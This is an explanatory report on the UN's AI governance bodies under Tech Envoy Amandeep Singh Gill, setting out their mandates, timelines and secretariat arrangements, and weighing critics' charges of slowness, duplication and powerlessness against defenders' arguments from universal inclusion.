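# Criticism and defence of the UN's AI governance work under Tech Envoy Amandeep Singh Gill

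## How the UN's work on AI is organised and what the Tech Envoy controls

AI governance means the rules, standards and institutions through which governments and companies steer the development and use of artificial intelligence. Since 2023 the United Nations has set up three bodies to work on it globally. The High-level Advisory Body on AI (the Advisory Body) was a temporary group of 39 experts who advised the Secretary-General, António Guterres, in 2023 and 2024. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (the Scientific Panel) has 40 experts, who report each year on the evidence about AI. The Global Dialogue on AI Governance (the Global Dialogue) is a yearly meeting of member states, companies, researchers and civil society. Amandeep Singh Gill, a former Indian ambassador, has been the Secretary-General's envoy on technology (the Tech Envoy) since 2022 and has had a part in all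 three.

Critics call the UN's AI work slow, duplicative and powerless, and say it has paid too little attention to the most dangerous AI systems. Defenders answer that only the UN gives every country a voice. "The UN" in this argument can mean the member states, the Secretary-General, a specialised agency, a group of independent experts or Gill's own office. Their powers differ a good deal, so a criticism that is fair to one can be wrong about another.

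### The envoy and his office

The idea of a UN technology envoy is older than the present wave of AI. *About the Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies*, published by Gill's office (UN ODET), traces it to the High-level Panel on Digital Cooperation, which Guterres had convened in 2018. In June 2019 the panel suggested that an envoy could spot new problems early, offer "light-touch coordination" to those working on them and advise the Secretary-General. Guterres took up the idea in his 2020 Roadmap for Digital Cooperation, under which the envoy would advise the UN's senior leadership on trends in technology and act as a "first port of call" for governments, companies and civil society. Neither text gave the envoy power to make rules. The office also had to respect the mandates of other UN entities, so it could coordinate their work but not give them instructions.

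Gill became envoy in June 2022. He had been executive director and co-lead of the 2018–2019 panel that proposed the post, and before that India's ambassador to the Conference on Disarmament in Geneva.

At the start of 2025, Gill's office became the UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies (ODET), and he became Under-Secretary-General and Special Envoy for Digital and Emerging Technologies. Guterres had proposed the change in response to a request from member states in the Global Digital Compact, their non-binding agreement on digital policy of September 2024, according to *UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies established*, by the digital-policy project CADE. The General Assembly approved it on 24 December 2024. The office's five tasks, according to UN ODET's *A new UN Office for Digital and Emerging Technologies* (2025), are to advocate digital cooperation, host policy discussions,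 advise UN leaders, strengthen coordination across the UN system and support the follow-up to the Compact. ODET therefore has a mandate from member states to advise, persuade and support, but no authority over governments, companies or other agencies.

### From the Advisory Body to the first Global Dialogue

Guterres convened the Advisory Body on 26 October 2023, for 12 months. According to the United Nations' *About the UN Secretary-General's High-level Advisory Body on AI*, its members came from 33 countries, were chosen from more than 2,000 nominations, and finished an interim report that December, in under two months. They then held 18 expert sessions, each on a single subject, and received more than 250 written submissions. Their final report, *Governing AI for Humanity*, appeared in September 2024 and made seven recommendations.

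When Gill defends that report's recommendations, he is defending work he helped to produce. The body's terms of reference provided for 38 members and "a member Secretary", and placed a small, donor-funded secretariat in his office. He is on the list of members. The terms of reference also allowed for detailed plans for a new international AI agency. The members discussed an agency, but preferred a light network of bodies and left any move towards creating one to member states.

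On 22 September 2024, UN member states adopted the Global Digital Compact, in which they decided to create a scientific panel and start a dialogue. They agreed the terms for both by consensus on 26 August 2025, in General Assembly resolution 79/325, *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025).

An open call that autumn drew more than 2,600 applications for the Scientific Panel from over 140 countries. ODET reviewed the candidates with two specialised agencies: the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), which runs the AI for Good summit, and UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. In February 2026 Guterres recommended 40 people and the General Assembly appointed them. The consensus of the previous August no longer held by then, and *UN creates first global AI safety panel as tech insiders sound alarm* (Desmarais, 2026) reported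 strong opposition from the United States. The panel first met on 3 March and published a preliminary report on 1 July.

The first Global Dialogue followed in Geneva on 6–7 July, two years and eight months after Guterres had convened the Advisory Body. UN ODET's *Global Cooperation on AI Governance* counts more than 3,000 participants and representatives from 163 countries, including six heads of state or government and over 60 ministers. Guterres announced several initiatives there, according to *A Defining Moment for the United Nations and the Future of AI* (Hickok, Rotenberg and colleagues, 2026). Two of them, a Global Fund for AI and a network for AI capacity-building (helping countries gain the skills, computing power, data and institutions to use and govern AI), match recommendations of the Advisory Body.

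### What became of the seven recommendations

| Recommendation, September 2024 | State by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| 1. International scientific panel | Exists; members appointed February 2026, preliminary report July 2026 |
| 2. Policy dialogue, twice a year | Exists, but once a year; first session July 2026 |
| 3. AI standards exchange | Not part of resolution 79/325; not among the AI activities that ODET lists |
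| 4. Capacity development network | Guterres announced a network in July 2026 |
| 5. Global fund for AI | Guterres reported on financing options in July 2025 and announced a fund in July 2026 |
| 6. Global AI data framework | Not part of resolution 79/325; not among the AI activities that ODET lists |
| 7. AI office in the UN Secretariat | ODET, since January 2025, with a remit for digital technology in general |

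The entries for the standards exchange and the data framework are weak evidence that either idea has lapsed. Either project could go ahead without ODET, because ITU writes its own AI standards and the Advisory Body wanted an agency such as the UN Commission on International Trade Law to start work on data. The fund is also hard to judge from its announcement. Guterres set out voluntary financing options in 2025, so its size will presumably depend on what donors give.

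Member states trimmed even the recommendations they accepted. The Advisory Body had asked the panel for quarterly research digests as well as an annual report; the General Assembly asked for one annual report and let the panel decide whether to issue further briefs. The Advisory Body had also wanted governments to use the dialogue to voluntarily share AI incidents that overwhelmed their own agencies. The Assembly's list of topics omits this but includes safe and trustworthy AI, gaps in capacity, human rights, human oversight and open-source models.

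### The mandates of the panel and the Dialogue

Members of the Scientific Panel serve three-year terms in a personal capacity. They synthesise existing research and do not conduct their own. Their annual report must be "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive". The General Assembly excluded military AI from the work of both the panel and the Dialogue. No more than two members may share a nationality or an employer, none may be a UN employee, and all must disclose conflicts of interest. The panel has 19 women and 21 men. Its members elected Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist and Turing Award winner, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist and Nobel Peace Prize laureate, as co-chairs. Most members are academics, but the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Panel Members* also lists researchers from Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and Salesforce.

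Governments have less control over this panel than over the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC), the usual model for an international scientific assessment. IPCC reports take six to seven years, and governments review the drafts and approve the summaries. Tony Oweke, who represented the bloc of 134 developing countries in UN negotiations on AI, explains in *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that the bloc sought some government guidance for the AI panel and that richer countries fiercely opposed it. The resulting resolution contains no rules of procedure, so the panel's 40 experts had to write their own while drafting their first report.

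The Global Dialogue lasts up to two days a year. The President of the General Assembly appoints two co-chairs for each session, one from a developed and one from a developing country. The co-chairs for 2026 were Egriselda López of El Salvador and Rein Tammsaar of Estonia. The co-chairs choose the main topics and write a non-binding summary. Those of the second session must also hold talks among governments to agree on "common understandings" about priorities for international AI governance, which is the closest either body is expected to come to a negotiated result.

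The Dialogue's second session, the only one now scheduled, will take place in New York on 3–4 May 2027. The General Assembly decided that the Dialogue should meet annually, but it set venues only for 2026 and 2027. It can also decide the future of the Dialogue and the expert panel when it reviews the Global Digital Compact, at the session that opens in September 2027. The experts' three-year terms run into early 2029, so the Assembly could reshape the panel while its first members are still serving.

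### Who runs the panel's secretariat

Two well-placed accounts conflict on whether the secretariat sits within ODET. Oweke writes that member states were "unwilling to vest secretariat support" in ODET and wanted to draw on all the UN entities with a mandate on AI. Tucker, Dignum and colleagues (2026), in *UN Scientific Panel on AI's Preliminary Report Does Not Establish Its Independence*, place the secretariat within ODET and call for a firewall between it and the panel's science, because ODET has its own policy mandate. Virginia Dignum sat on the Advisory Body.

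Resolution 79/325 fits Oweke's account of what states wanted. The General Assembly asked the Secretary-General to arrange "appropriate Secretariat support" from across the UN system, within existing resources, and named only the Inter-Agency Working Group on AI. The resolution neither mentioned ODET nor ruled it out. Guterres then made the choice. He told the members of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI at their first meeting that Gill would coordinate their secretariat and that ITU and UNESCO would help to staff it (*Amid Rising Global Tensions, Secretary-General Urges Trusted Scientific Guidance on Artificial Intelligence*). The panel's *FAQ* describes the same arrangement.

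ODET leads the secretariat but shares it with ITU and UNESCO. Tucker and colleagues are therefore right about who is in charge, though describing the secretariat as "within" ODET leaves out the other two agencies' staff. The panel says that the secretariat does not direct its scientific work and that its findings need no UN approval. It also says the secretariat provides logistical and administrative support, and "other substantive support as requested by the Panel". "Substantive" support leaves some room for influence, which Tucker and colleagues want a firewall to prevent.

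ODET, the Secretary-General's executive office, ITU and UNESCO form a joint secretariat for the Global Dialogue. The United Nations (2026) set out this arrangement before the Geneva session.

### What Gill decides and what others decide

Gill controls ODET's advice to the Secretary-General, its follow-up to the Compact, its efforts to coordinate the UN system and its small AI governance lab in Valencia, Spain. He also coordinates the panel's secretariat, and his office helped to screen the panel's candidates. An official who organises meetings, arranges support and advises the Secretary-General can influence what happens, and critics may fairly ask how openly Gill does so.

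Gill cannot give the UN power to enforce rules on AI. Member states gave neither the panel nor the Dialogue regulatory powers, and only they could add them. They also decided to hold the Dialogue yearly and to exclude military AI. Bengio, Ressa and the panel's 38 other members are responsible for the contents of its report, including its treatment of catastrophic risk. ITU, which runs the AI for Good summit, is a separate agency with its own Secretary-General, Doreen Bogdan-Martin, although the General Assembly placed the first Dialogue next to the summit in Geneva. Gill also has little control over funding. The Assembly gave the new bodies no additional budget and invited voluntary contributions. Tucker and colleagues name the panel's funders as Germany, Japan, Spain and the Omidyar Network Fund, a private donor.

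### The change of Secretary-General

Guterres leaves office on 31 December 2026. The Security Council must recommend his successor to the General Assembly, but on 5 December it was still voting on eight candidates. Rebeca Grynspan of Costa Rica led its tenth straw poll, on 30 November, with 11 votes in favour and four against, but two of the four came from permanent members, who hold a veto, according to ABC News' *UN still hasn't agreed on its next secretary-general* (2026). Officials have been drawing up contingency plans, including an acting chief or a longer term for Guterres, according to The Straits Times' *UN could soon be leaderless as race to succeed Guterres stalls* (2026).

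ODET looks fairly secure because the General Assembly established it. Gill's position is less secure because he is the Secretary-General's envoy, and a new Secretary-General could keep him, replace him or change the post. ODET still lists him as its head, and neither he nor the UN appears to have announced whether he will stay into 2027.

The next Secretary-General will take over at an awkward time for ODET, with a Dialogue due in May and the review of the Compact later in the year. Schoemaker (2026), who heads work on digital technology at the UN University's policy research centre, warns in *UN's Global Digital Compact Review Could Sideline the Global South* that the scope of that review may already have been decided by 1 January. A caretaker Secretary-General would probably leave senior appointments to the eventual successor, in which case ODET would prepare the New York session without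 knowing who would lead the office afterwards.

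## The case for the UN: legitimacy and the inclusion of all countries

In September 2023, a month before Guterres convened the Advisory Body, the Associated Press asked Gill what the UN could bring to AI governance that other groups of governments could not. He named inclusiveness, legitimacy and authority (Peltz, 2023, *The UN’s tech policy chief is optimistic about AI*).

Gill used "inclusiveness" to mean bringing in many more countries than existing initiatives had. In his view, the UN's legitimacy comes from its record with biological, chemical, nuclear and space technology, where it has helped countries prevent misuse and share in peaceful uses. Its authority comes partly from agreements that governments have already made at the UN, such as the human rights treaties. Gill admitted that bringing in more countries was not enough, and that the UN also had to hold a "meaningful, substantive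 discussion", involve companies and civil society properly, and work faster than it usually does.

### Human rights treaties as a source of pressure

Gill argues that voluntary AI commitments made at the UN carry authority because the governments making them have also joined binding human rights treaties. Those treaties already oblige a government to prevent AI systems from shutting out communities or violating people's rights, whether or not it has passed a law on AI. Linking the voluntary commitments to these obligations creates what Gill called "a kind of compliance pressure". The UN can apply such pressure through the expert committees that monitor the treaties and through the Universal Periodic Review, in which states examine one another's human rights records.

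The pressure falls on governments, so it affects an AI company only if a government acts. It is also weak against a state that has not joined the relevant treaty or does not mind criticism. The argument is strongest for harms that human rights law already covers, such as discrimination and intrusive surveillance.

It also needs governments that are willing to cite the treaties, and many did not do so at the 2026 Dialogue. EJIL: Talk!'s *Dialogue as Governance* (2026) compares the delegations' statements in Geneva. The Group of 77 and China, the bloc of 134 developing countries, did not mention human rights, dignity or freedom, and neither did Türkiye or Japan. The European Union, Australia and Uruguay all called for AI grounded in international human rights law. Uruguay had spoken for the G77 at a consultation in April, according to the bloc's *Statement on behalf of the Group of 77 and China*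 (2026). The bloc's silence may therefore reflect what 134 governments could agree to say together, and it does not release any of them from a treaty. But a government that leaves human rights out of its own statement on AI is unlikely to press others on the subject.

### Seven countries in everything, 118 in nothing

The Advisory Body's main evidence that most of the world had been left out came from counting the parties to seven major AI agreements and declarations from outside the UN. The seven members of the G7 were party to all of them, while 118 countries, about 61 per cent of the UN's 193 members, were party to none.

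The count appeared in a draft of the final report that leaked in July 2024, and Cameron Kerry, a fellow at the Brookings Institution, found it unpersuasive. In *The good, the not-so-good, and the ugly of the UN's blueprint*, Kerry (2024) thought it natural for the G7 to go first, because its members had the most advanced AI and so had the most pressing need to act and the resources to do it. He also argued that the count missed other ways of taking part. The G7 invites leaders from the African Union and elsewhere to its summits, and 53 countries had joined a group of "friends" of its Hiroshima process, which produced a code of conduct for AI developers. He added that all UN member states had taken part in adopting UNESCO's recommendations on the ethics of AI.

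These examples weaken the Advisory Body's case only slightly. Kerry names 19 countries of the Global South that took part in the main forums outside the UN. Even if all 19 were among the 118, which is unlikely, 99 countries would still be left out. Governments invited to a G7 summit as guests can argue their views but do not adopt its texts. The only example that covers every country is UNESCO, which is a UN agency, so it supports the Advisory Body's case more than Kerry's.

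The figure shows that, by mid-2024, most governments had not joined the main agreements made outside the UN. It does not measure influence, since a country can sign a declaration that others have written. It also does not show that the 118 suffered from being outside, or that a new UN forum was the right remedy. Later initiatives have been selective too. *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* (Tanner, Kerry and colleagues, 2026) reports that, by the summer of 2026, Pax Silica, an American-led group on technology supply chains, had 24 signatories, and 29 countries had signed the agreement to set up China's World AI Cooperation Organization.

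Kerry called the UN's broad membership "a decisive comparative advantage" and wanted the UN to concentrate on spreading access to AI and the skills to use it. He objected to a wider role in policy, which he preferred to leave to networks of smaller groups. He therefore disagrees with the Advisory Body about whether universal membership, which qualifies the UN to help poorer countries use AI, also qualifies it to align national rules and manage risks.

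Carme Artigas, the Advisory Body's co-chair and a former Spanish secretary of state for digitalisation, made the case for the UN at a press conference in Geneva two days before Kerry's article appeared (United Nations, *Office of the Secretary-General's Envoy on Technology*, 2024). She said that new international initiatives on AI had risen from about three a year to six in 2023 and seven in the first half of 2024, but that none of them included every country. She thought they tended to preserve a status quo in which many states, especially in the Global South, had no part in decisions.

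Artigas also made a practical argument, which is the better answer to Kerry. Preventing a race to the bottom on safety requires cooperation from countries that are not like-minded, and a club of like-minded countries excludes them by design. Her colleague Seydina Moussa Ndiaye, a lecturer at a Senegalese university, argued more modestly that each state would decide for itself what to do with the recommendations, but that they would give the Global South places to be heard.

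### David Kaye's qualified support

David Kaye, a law professor at the University of California, Irvine, and the UN's special rapporteur on freedom of expression from 2014 to 2020, supported the UN's role but criticised the Advisory Body's drafting. In *Evaluating the UN AI Advisory Body Interim Report*, Kaye (2024) agreed that the UN's value lies in rules that all its members have committed to. He found that, of the leading regulatory efforts at the time, only the Council of Europe's draft treaty was expressly based on international law. In his view, the European Union, the United States and China might protect their own people, but their rules did not address the effects of AI on people elsewhere.

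Kaye's main complaint was that the interim report invoked human rights law but never mentioned the Office of the High Commissioner for Human Rights (OHCHR), the UN office responsible for it. The omission weakens Gill's argument about authority in particular, because treaties put pressure on governments only if somebody monitors how governments apply them. Kaye also noted that the Advisory Body had not cited the UN's Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which set out what states must do about harm by companies and what companies should do themselves.

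Kaye was equally unhappy with the vague role for groups other than governments. The Advisory Body wrote of "collaboration" among many stakeholders, which he thought might fall short of letting them govern. He accepted that states would make the final decisions at the UN, but he wanted civil society, academics and technical experts to be accredited participants who could also chair the resulting bodies.

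By 2026 the UN had met part of this criticism. Human rights was one of the Dialogue's four themes, and a member state and a "relevant stakeholder" from outside government were to co-chair each thematic session. But OHCHR is still not one of the four bodies in the Dialogue's secretariat. Kaye had described the office as badly under-resourced. Two and a half years later, in the Global Network Initiative's *Civil Society Read Out Report* (2026), five coalitions of campaign groups asked the organisers to press for adequate resources for it.

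### Who came to Geneva

Delegations from 163 countries attended the Global Dialogue, according to the United Nations' *Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. CADE's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance Co-Chairs' Summary finally published* reports that the 3,000 or more participants also came from over 1,000 organisations outside government. Other counts differ. The day after the event, its co-chairs spoke of 2,200 participants from over 100 countries, while *The EU at the AI for Good 2026 Summit* (2026), from the European Union's diplomatic service (EEAS), gives over 4,200 participants from more than 170 countries. The figure of 163 is the safest because it comes from the organisers and counts delegations. All 193 member states had the right to attend, but at least 30 appear to have been absent, although Tanner and colleagues write that all 193 sat at the same table.

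Attendance was already high in 2025. The *2025 AI Governance Dialogue Co-Chairs Statement* (Al Mesmar and Bouverot, 2025) reported participants from around 170 countries at that year's ITU summit, though that number included people from companies, universities and civil society. The standing of governments changed in 2026. ITU said that under the General Assembly's mandate, developing countries take part with full standing to shape the outcome and "not as observers".

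In April, the Group of 77 asked for support with travel to the Dialogue in Geneva. Rein Tammsaar, the Dialogue's Estonian co-chair, later acknowledged complaints that it had not accommodated every member state, and pointed to efforts to pay for delegates who could not otherwise travel.

### What poorer countries gained

The clearest gain was influence over the agenda. *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance* (Aneja and Gupta, 2026), by two researchers at Digital Futures Lab in India, reports that more than half of the written suggestions during the preparations came from Asia and Africa. Another of the four themes was the divide between countries with and without AI, and Senegal's digital minister co-chaired the session on it. In the United Nations' *Opening of the Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, Tammsaar's co-chair, Egriselda López of El Salvador, said that many states had been eager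 "to finally have a say". A co-chair could be expected to speak well of her own event, but some outsiders agreed. Tanner and colleagues summarise a closed discussion among AI policy specialists later in July, without naming the speakers. More than one participant called Geneva the first genuine opportunity for governments of the Global South to shape the direction of AI governance, though others there found the talk abstract.

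The agenda influenced the outcome. The South Centre, an intergovernmental organisation of developing countries, argued in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026) that access to AI without the capability to use it is not inclusion. Many in Geneva shared this view. The co-chairs took much the same position in their summary, which calls for "capacity, not access alone", according to the UN Innovation Network's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*. Poorer countries left with a better statement of their problem and a proposal for a fund. But the South Centre had asked for "measurable, financed, and auditable outcomes", and the co-chairs' four points of agreement contain no sums of money, deadlines or named bodies to do the work.

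### The charge that inclusion is symbolic

Shortly before the Dialogue, three members of the campaign group AI Safety Asia called the UN the only forum in which every country has an equal seat (Bąk, Sarin and Mak, 2026, *The World Doesn't Need Another UN AI Declaration. It Needs Architecture*). But they warned that the Dialogue would become "a symbolic event" unless it ended with a few workstreams, people in charge of them and a schedule for reporting back.

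Many who attended made a similar complaint about their own part in it. The Global Network Initiative, an alliance of companies, human rights groups, investors and academics, helped bring 180 people together in Geneva the day after the Dialogue. Some civil society groups there said they had had no chance to engage and described consultations as "more monologue than dialogue", according to its *Report on Designing AI Governance* (2026). López conceded that Indigenous peoples, environmental groups and women's groups had been missing, partly because of language barriers. The five civil society coalitions also asked for help with visas and more direct exchange with governments.

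The Global Network Initiative's *Governing AI Together* (2026) concludes that the UN has created platforms for exchange but has not moved from "symbolic inclusion to actual agency" for affected communities. Of the 180 people at the meeting it draws on, 70 came from civil society and 19 from governments. It therefore offers good evidence of how campaigners fared but little about delegates from poorer states. Their experiences can differ, because a government may gain a voice at the UN even if its citizens have none.

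Aneja and Gupta credit the Dialogue with bringing long-standing civil society concerns, such as the concentration of power in a few companies, into a meeting of governments. But they found that speakers seldom identified who was responsible for the harms under discussion, and that the Dialogue treated wider access to AI as good in itself. They also criticise the absence of the United States, although a White House adviser did speak. She was sent at working level, while other countries sent ministers and heads of government.

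Giving every country an equal seat also makes agreement harder. The Center on International Cooperation's *The UN Has Built a Universal Forum for AI Governance* (2026) describes the inclusiveness that gives the UN its legitimacy as also its greatest difficulty, because 193 governments tend to settle on the least that all of them can accept. The co-chairs of the 2027 session will face this problem when they try to negotiate common understandings.

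### Computing power and the proposed fund

A seat at the UN does not give a country computing power. Tanner and colleagues cite figures from the Scientific Panel that give the United States roughly 75 per cent of the computing power in the world's 500 largest AI supercomputers and China about 15 per cent. Researchers across Africa have fewer than 1,000 advanced chips on which they can train models in local languages, according to GeekWire's (2026) account of a speech Gill gave that May.

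Gill acknowledges the imbalance. In May he spoke of an "immense concentration of tech power and wealth", and in 2023 he told the Associated Press that this concentration worried him. He proposes supporting local research and community projects so that countries have the capacity to participate effectively. He also pointed to the Scientific Panel, which has seven members from Africa and two each from the United States and China.

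Bradley McNeil, a doctoral researcher at McMaster University in Canada, thinks this remedy could make matters worse. In *UN Scientific Panel Warns of AI Concentration, But UN’s Vision Entrenches It* (2026), he argues that spreading AI quickly and reducing the power of the companies that dominate it are different goals. A country can build its own data centre through a domestic firm and still depend on Nvidia's chips, Amazon's or Microsoft's cloud services and OpenAI's models. Similarly, he argues, if the proposed Global Fund for AI depends on the dominant technology companies for money, computing time, models or training, countries may gain access to AI but remain reliant on those companies.

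Chatham House's *Can the UN close the global AI gap?* (2026) takes a middle position, arguing that the UN cannot counter the dominance of the United States and China but can strengthen the collective position of other countries. These countries could, for example, pool computing resources or agree on common terms and ways of reporting incidents, so that they would not have to choose between incompatible American, Chinese and European systems. This goal is more modest than an equal say over AI, but more believable because it does not need the consent of either power.

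The strength of McNeil's objection depends on who pays into the fund and on what terms. Cash that governments could spend as they chose would create less dependence than credits for one company's cloud service. The South Centre supports the fund as a way to pay for infrastructure. Lean (2026), in *Southern civil society groups call for fair AI governance*, reports that two networks of civil society groups from developing countries have proposed something more ambitious, a public computing facility that researchers across the South could share.

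Countries without much computing power are already negotiating with AI companies on their own. In the United Nations' *Bridging AI divides* (2026), a transcript of the session in Geneva, El Salvador's vice-president, Félix Ulloa, says his government put Google's classroom software into state schools and then agreed with Elon Musk that xAI would provide free AI tutors for every pupil in them. Even if a UN fund took contributions from such companies, it might give a country like El Salvador more choice than it has when it negotiates with them alone.

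## The case against: slow, duplicative and without enforcement

Decisions involving 193 governments take time, and Gill was answering complaints about the delay before the Advisory Body existed. In the Carnegie Council's interview *Technology Governance and the Role of Multilateralism, with Amandeep Singh Gill* (February 2023), Wendell Wallach began by asking why the UN's progress on technology was "so slow and so frustrating". Wallach wanted international governance of AI but doubted that the UN could provide it. If it could not, he said, people would have to build something outside the UN.

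Gill replied that the UN rests on the sovereign equality of states. Every country has a say, and governments differ widely in how well they understand a technology, so agreement takes time. He called this "a tradeoff that we must embrace", because small groups of like-minded countries would leave others behind. He also thought the UN could sometimes move faster if it prepared thoroughly, involved companies and researchers early and used the flexibility in its rules of procedure.

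### Where the 32 months went

A little over 32 months passed between the launch of the Advisory Body and the opening of the first Global Dialogue.

| Period | Main work | Approximate length |
|---|---|---|
| 26 October to 21 December 2023 | Advisory Body writes its interim report | 2 months |
| December 2023 to 22 September 2024 | Advisory Body consults and writes its final report; states negotiate the Global Digital Compact | 9 months |
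| September 2024 to 26 August 2025 | States settle the terms of the panel and the Dialogue | 11 months |
| August 2025 to 12 February 2026 | Open call, screening and appointment of the panel | 5½ months |
| February to 6 July 2026 | Panel meets and writes its preliminary report; Dialogue opens | 5 months |

These dates only partly support Gill's explanation. Settling the terms among governments was the longest stage, but it took about a third of the time. Choosing 40 experts took another sixth, and the need for consensus among states explains that delay less well, because UN officials, including Gill's own office, did much of the work.

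The experts themselves worked quickly, taking eight weeks over the Advisory Body's interim report and four months over the panel's first, but this speed limited what they produced. Kaye thought the interim report was "obviously done quickly", with the "indefatigable" Gill pushing it forward, and found its principles too abstract to guide anyone yet. The panel's report is also preliminary, with the first comprehensive one due in 2027, according to the United Nations (2026).

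In 11 months, the governments reached consensus but agreed on little detail. Oweke recalls that they could not agree on a fuller set of principles for the panel and adopted a vague resolution "out of political expediency". The United States called for a vote on a different resolution that same day but let the AI resolution pass, according to the United Nations' meeting record, *General Assembly Takes Action on Drafts on Security Council Equitable Representation*. Less than six months later, the United States voted against the panel's members. Stokel-Walker (2026), in *Can the United Nations Bring the World Together on AI?*, reports that Annalena Baerbock, then President of the General Assembly, admitted in Geneva that agreement among 193 states was "almost impossible".

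AI developed quickly in the meantime. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) cites a study in which the length of certain software tasks that leading AI systems can complete doubled every four to seven months. Over 32 months, that is roughly five to eight doublings, which would make the tasks about 24 times as long at the slower rate and 256 times as long at the faster one. This shows how far the technology could advance while governments decided who would study it, although the study measured software work and not how fast AI changed schools or hospitals.

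Gill replied again in July 2024, in TIME's *Amandeep Singh Gill*. He agreed that the gap in pace was one of the biggest challenges and said that treaties, the usual tools of his earlier career in arms control, fell short. He proposed a mix of soft (voluntary) and hard (binding) norms. He also wanted almost constant "software reboots", in which a scientific panel would keep updating governments' understanding of AI.

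The panel supplies these updates mostly once a year. That is far quicker than the IPCC, but at the rate above the software tasks would still double in length about two or three times between annual reports. The panel may issue briefs in between, though Oweke notes that these receive less scientific scrutiny. Tanner and colleagues list the subjects of the first briefs as the environment, child safety and how well governance instruments work. None of these is mainly about what the newest AI systems can do, the subject on which governments' knowledge goes out of date fastest.

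### Kerry's case for networks

Kerry argues that smaller groups move faster than the UN and already do much of the work it wants to take on. The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly rich democracies, adopted AI principles in 2019. It tracks national policies and AI incidents, and the European Union and the General Assembly have both used its definitions. After the AI safety summits in Britain and South Korea, several governments set up institutes to test new models. The G7 produced its code of conduct.

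Kerry saw what the Advisory Body considered a patchwork full of gaps as an example of what the economist Elinor Ostrom called "polycentric governance", in which many centres each do the work they are best equipped for, and the failure of one does not stop the others. He agreed that AI needs international cooperation, but not that it therefore needs global governance. He wrote that the Advisory Body had shown clear gaps in access to AI, but had not specified which tasks in managing risk or aligning national policies were not already being done.

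Kerry was judging a leaked draft, but his criticism also applies to the final report. Several passages he quoted remain almost unchanged. In it, the UN High-level Advisory Body on AI still proposed a policy dialogue to make national approaches compatible and a standards exchange that would evaluate other organisations' standards. The body also described the UN as an "enabling connector" among groups such as the G7 and the OECD, and said the UN should sometimes step aside.

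Member states then moved closer to Kerry's view by leaving out the standards exchange and the data framework, so the structure in place in 2026 is much smaller than the one he criticized.

The Scientific Panel's work still overlaps with the International AI Safety Report, which grew out of a British initiative. Yoshua Bengio co-chairs the panel and is also the report's lead author. In a discussion summarised by Tanner and colleagues, policy specialists found that the panel's report and the Safety Report covered many of the same issues, including biosecurity and disruption to jobs, and regarded this as a sign of convergence. The UN panel also covers subjects such as agriculture and culture, and the General Assembly appointed its members. A government that had no part in the British initiative may find the UN's version easier to trust, although there is little evidence yet that any has changed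 its policy because of it.

Kerry's networks have also proved less dependable than he hoped. Officials updated the reporting framework for the G7's code in May 2026, but the G7 leaders did not mention the process in their texts the following month, as Kerry and his co-authors report. An American executive order that June gave the institute housing the US government's AI testing centre only a consultative role in a new scheme for early access to advanced models. Networks can adapt quickly, but they can also lose strength soon after an important member loses interest.

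### Rivalry inside the UN

The UN also duplicates its own work. The Advisory Body admitted that coordination was lacking within the UN system, where many bodies deal with AI but none has a mandate that covers all of it. Oweke gives a harsher explanation. He writes that as donors give less, UN entities fight one another over mandates, lobby governments to strengthen their own position in negotiations and interpret the rules to suit themselves. His account is valuable because he saw the negotiations from the inside, but he names no agency and describes no specific incident.

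ITU's AI for Good Global Commission fits his description. ITU launched it on 2 July 2026, four days before the Dialogue opened, and it first met on 8 July, the day after the Dialogue closed. Its roughly 44 members include heads of state, UN agency heads and executives from companies such as Nvidia, Amazon, Microsoft and Anthropic. They also include James Manyika of Google, who co-chaired the Advisory Body with Carme Artigas. The commission's priority is to narrow digital divides, one of the Dialogue's four themes.

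ITU modelled the commission on the broadband commission it set up with UNESCO in 2010. Stokel-Walker points out that a quarter of the world's people were still offline 15 years later. He also reports that academics and civil society groups are missing from the new commission. Sonia Livingstone, a professor at the London School of Economics and a member of the UN's own Scientific Panel, signed an open letter objecting to this.

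None of this proves that ITU set out to compete with ODET. The two share the secretariats of the panel and the Dialogue, and a commission of chief executives can raise money and equipment in ways that a meeting of diplomats cannot. But a minister from a small country who came to Geneva that week to discuss the AI divide could do so at the Dialogue, ITU's summit and a separate UN forum on the information society, all of which involved ITU.

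In his 2023 interview, Gill was already asking whether UN organisations were competing for funding or developing similar ideas without working together, and said his office was looking into it. In *UN tech envoy talks AI governance and the private sector* (Cheney, 2026), he conceded that the many international forums on AI meant fragmentation and might look messy. He hoped that more countries would each take the lead on some aspect of AI, but did not propose merging the forums. He saw the Scientific Panel and India's AI summit as bridges for developing countries.

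Gill's position is now fairly close to Kerry's, since both accept that AI governance will have many centres. They differ over whether the UN should connect those centres or concentrate on helping poorer countries use AI. Gill's office can connect them only if other agencies let it.

### Seven functions and no agency

Critics are right that the UN cannot enforce anything, and the Advisory Body considered how that might change. The United Nations' *UN AI Advisory Body calls for grounding artificial intelligence in universal principles* (2023) describes seven functions of AI governance as the centrepiece of its interim report. The Advisory Body arranged them by "institutional hardness", from gathering evidence to enforcing law.

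The Advisory Body set out seven governance functions, ranging from soft to hard. The softest was scientific assessment of the kind the IPCC does. Next came making national rules compatible, agreeing on standards and ways to manage risk, helping people use AI (especially in poorer countries), and sharing expertise and resources across borders. One of the two hardest functions was monitoring risks and responding to emergencies, and the other was holding states to binding rules. Kaye noted that the Advisory Body did not say which of the seven the UN should take on.

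The bodies that the UN had set up or planned by December 2026 covered the softer functions but not the two hardest, emergency response and binding rules. In early 2024, Kaye wondered whether the final report would hesitate "in the face of undoubted resistance" from the most powerful players in AI, and it did hesitate on those two functions.

The Advisory Body gave several reasons for not proposing an agency. It concluded from its consultations that nobody had yet made the case for a body with powers of verification and enforcement, and that member states had little interest in an expensive one. It also doubted the usual comparison with the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors check that countries are not diverting nuclear material to weapons. Nuclear power depends on particular materials, which states largely control, whereas the most powerful AI is spread across companies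 and governments, and turning it into a weapon might be inexpensive and easy to hide.

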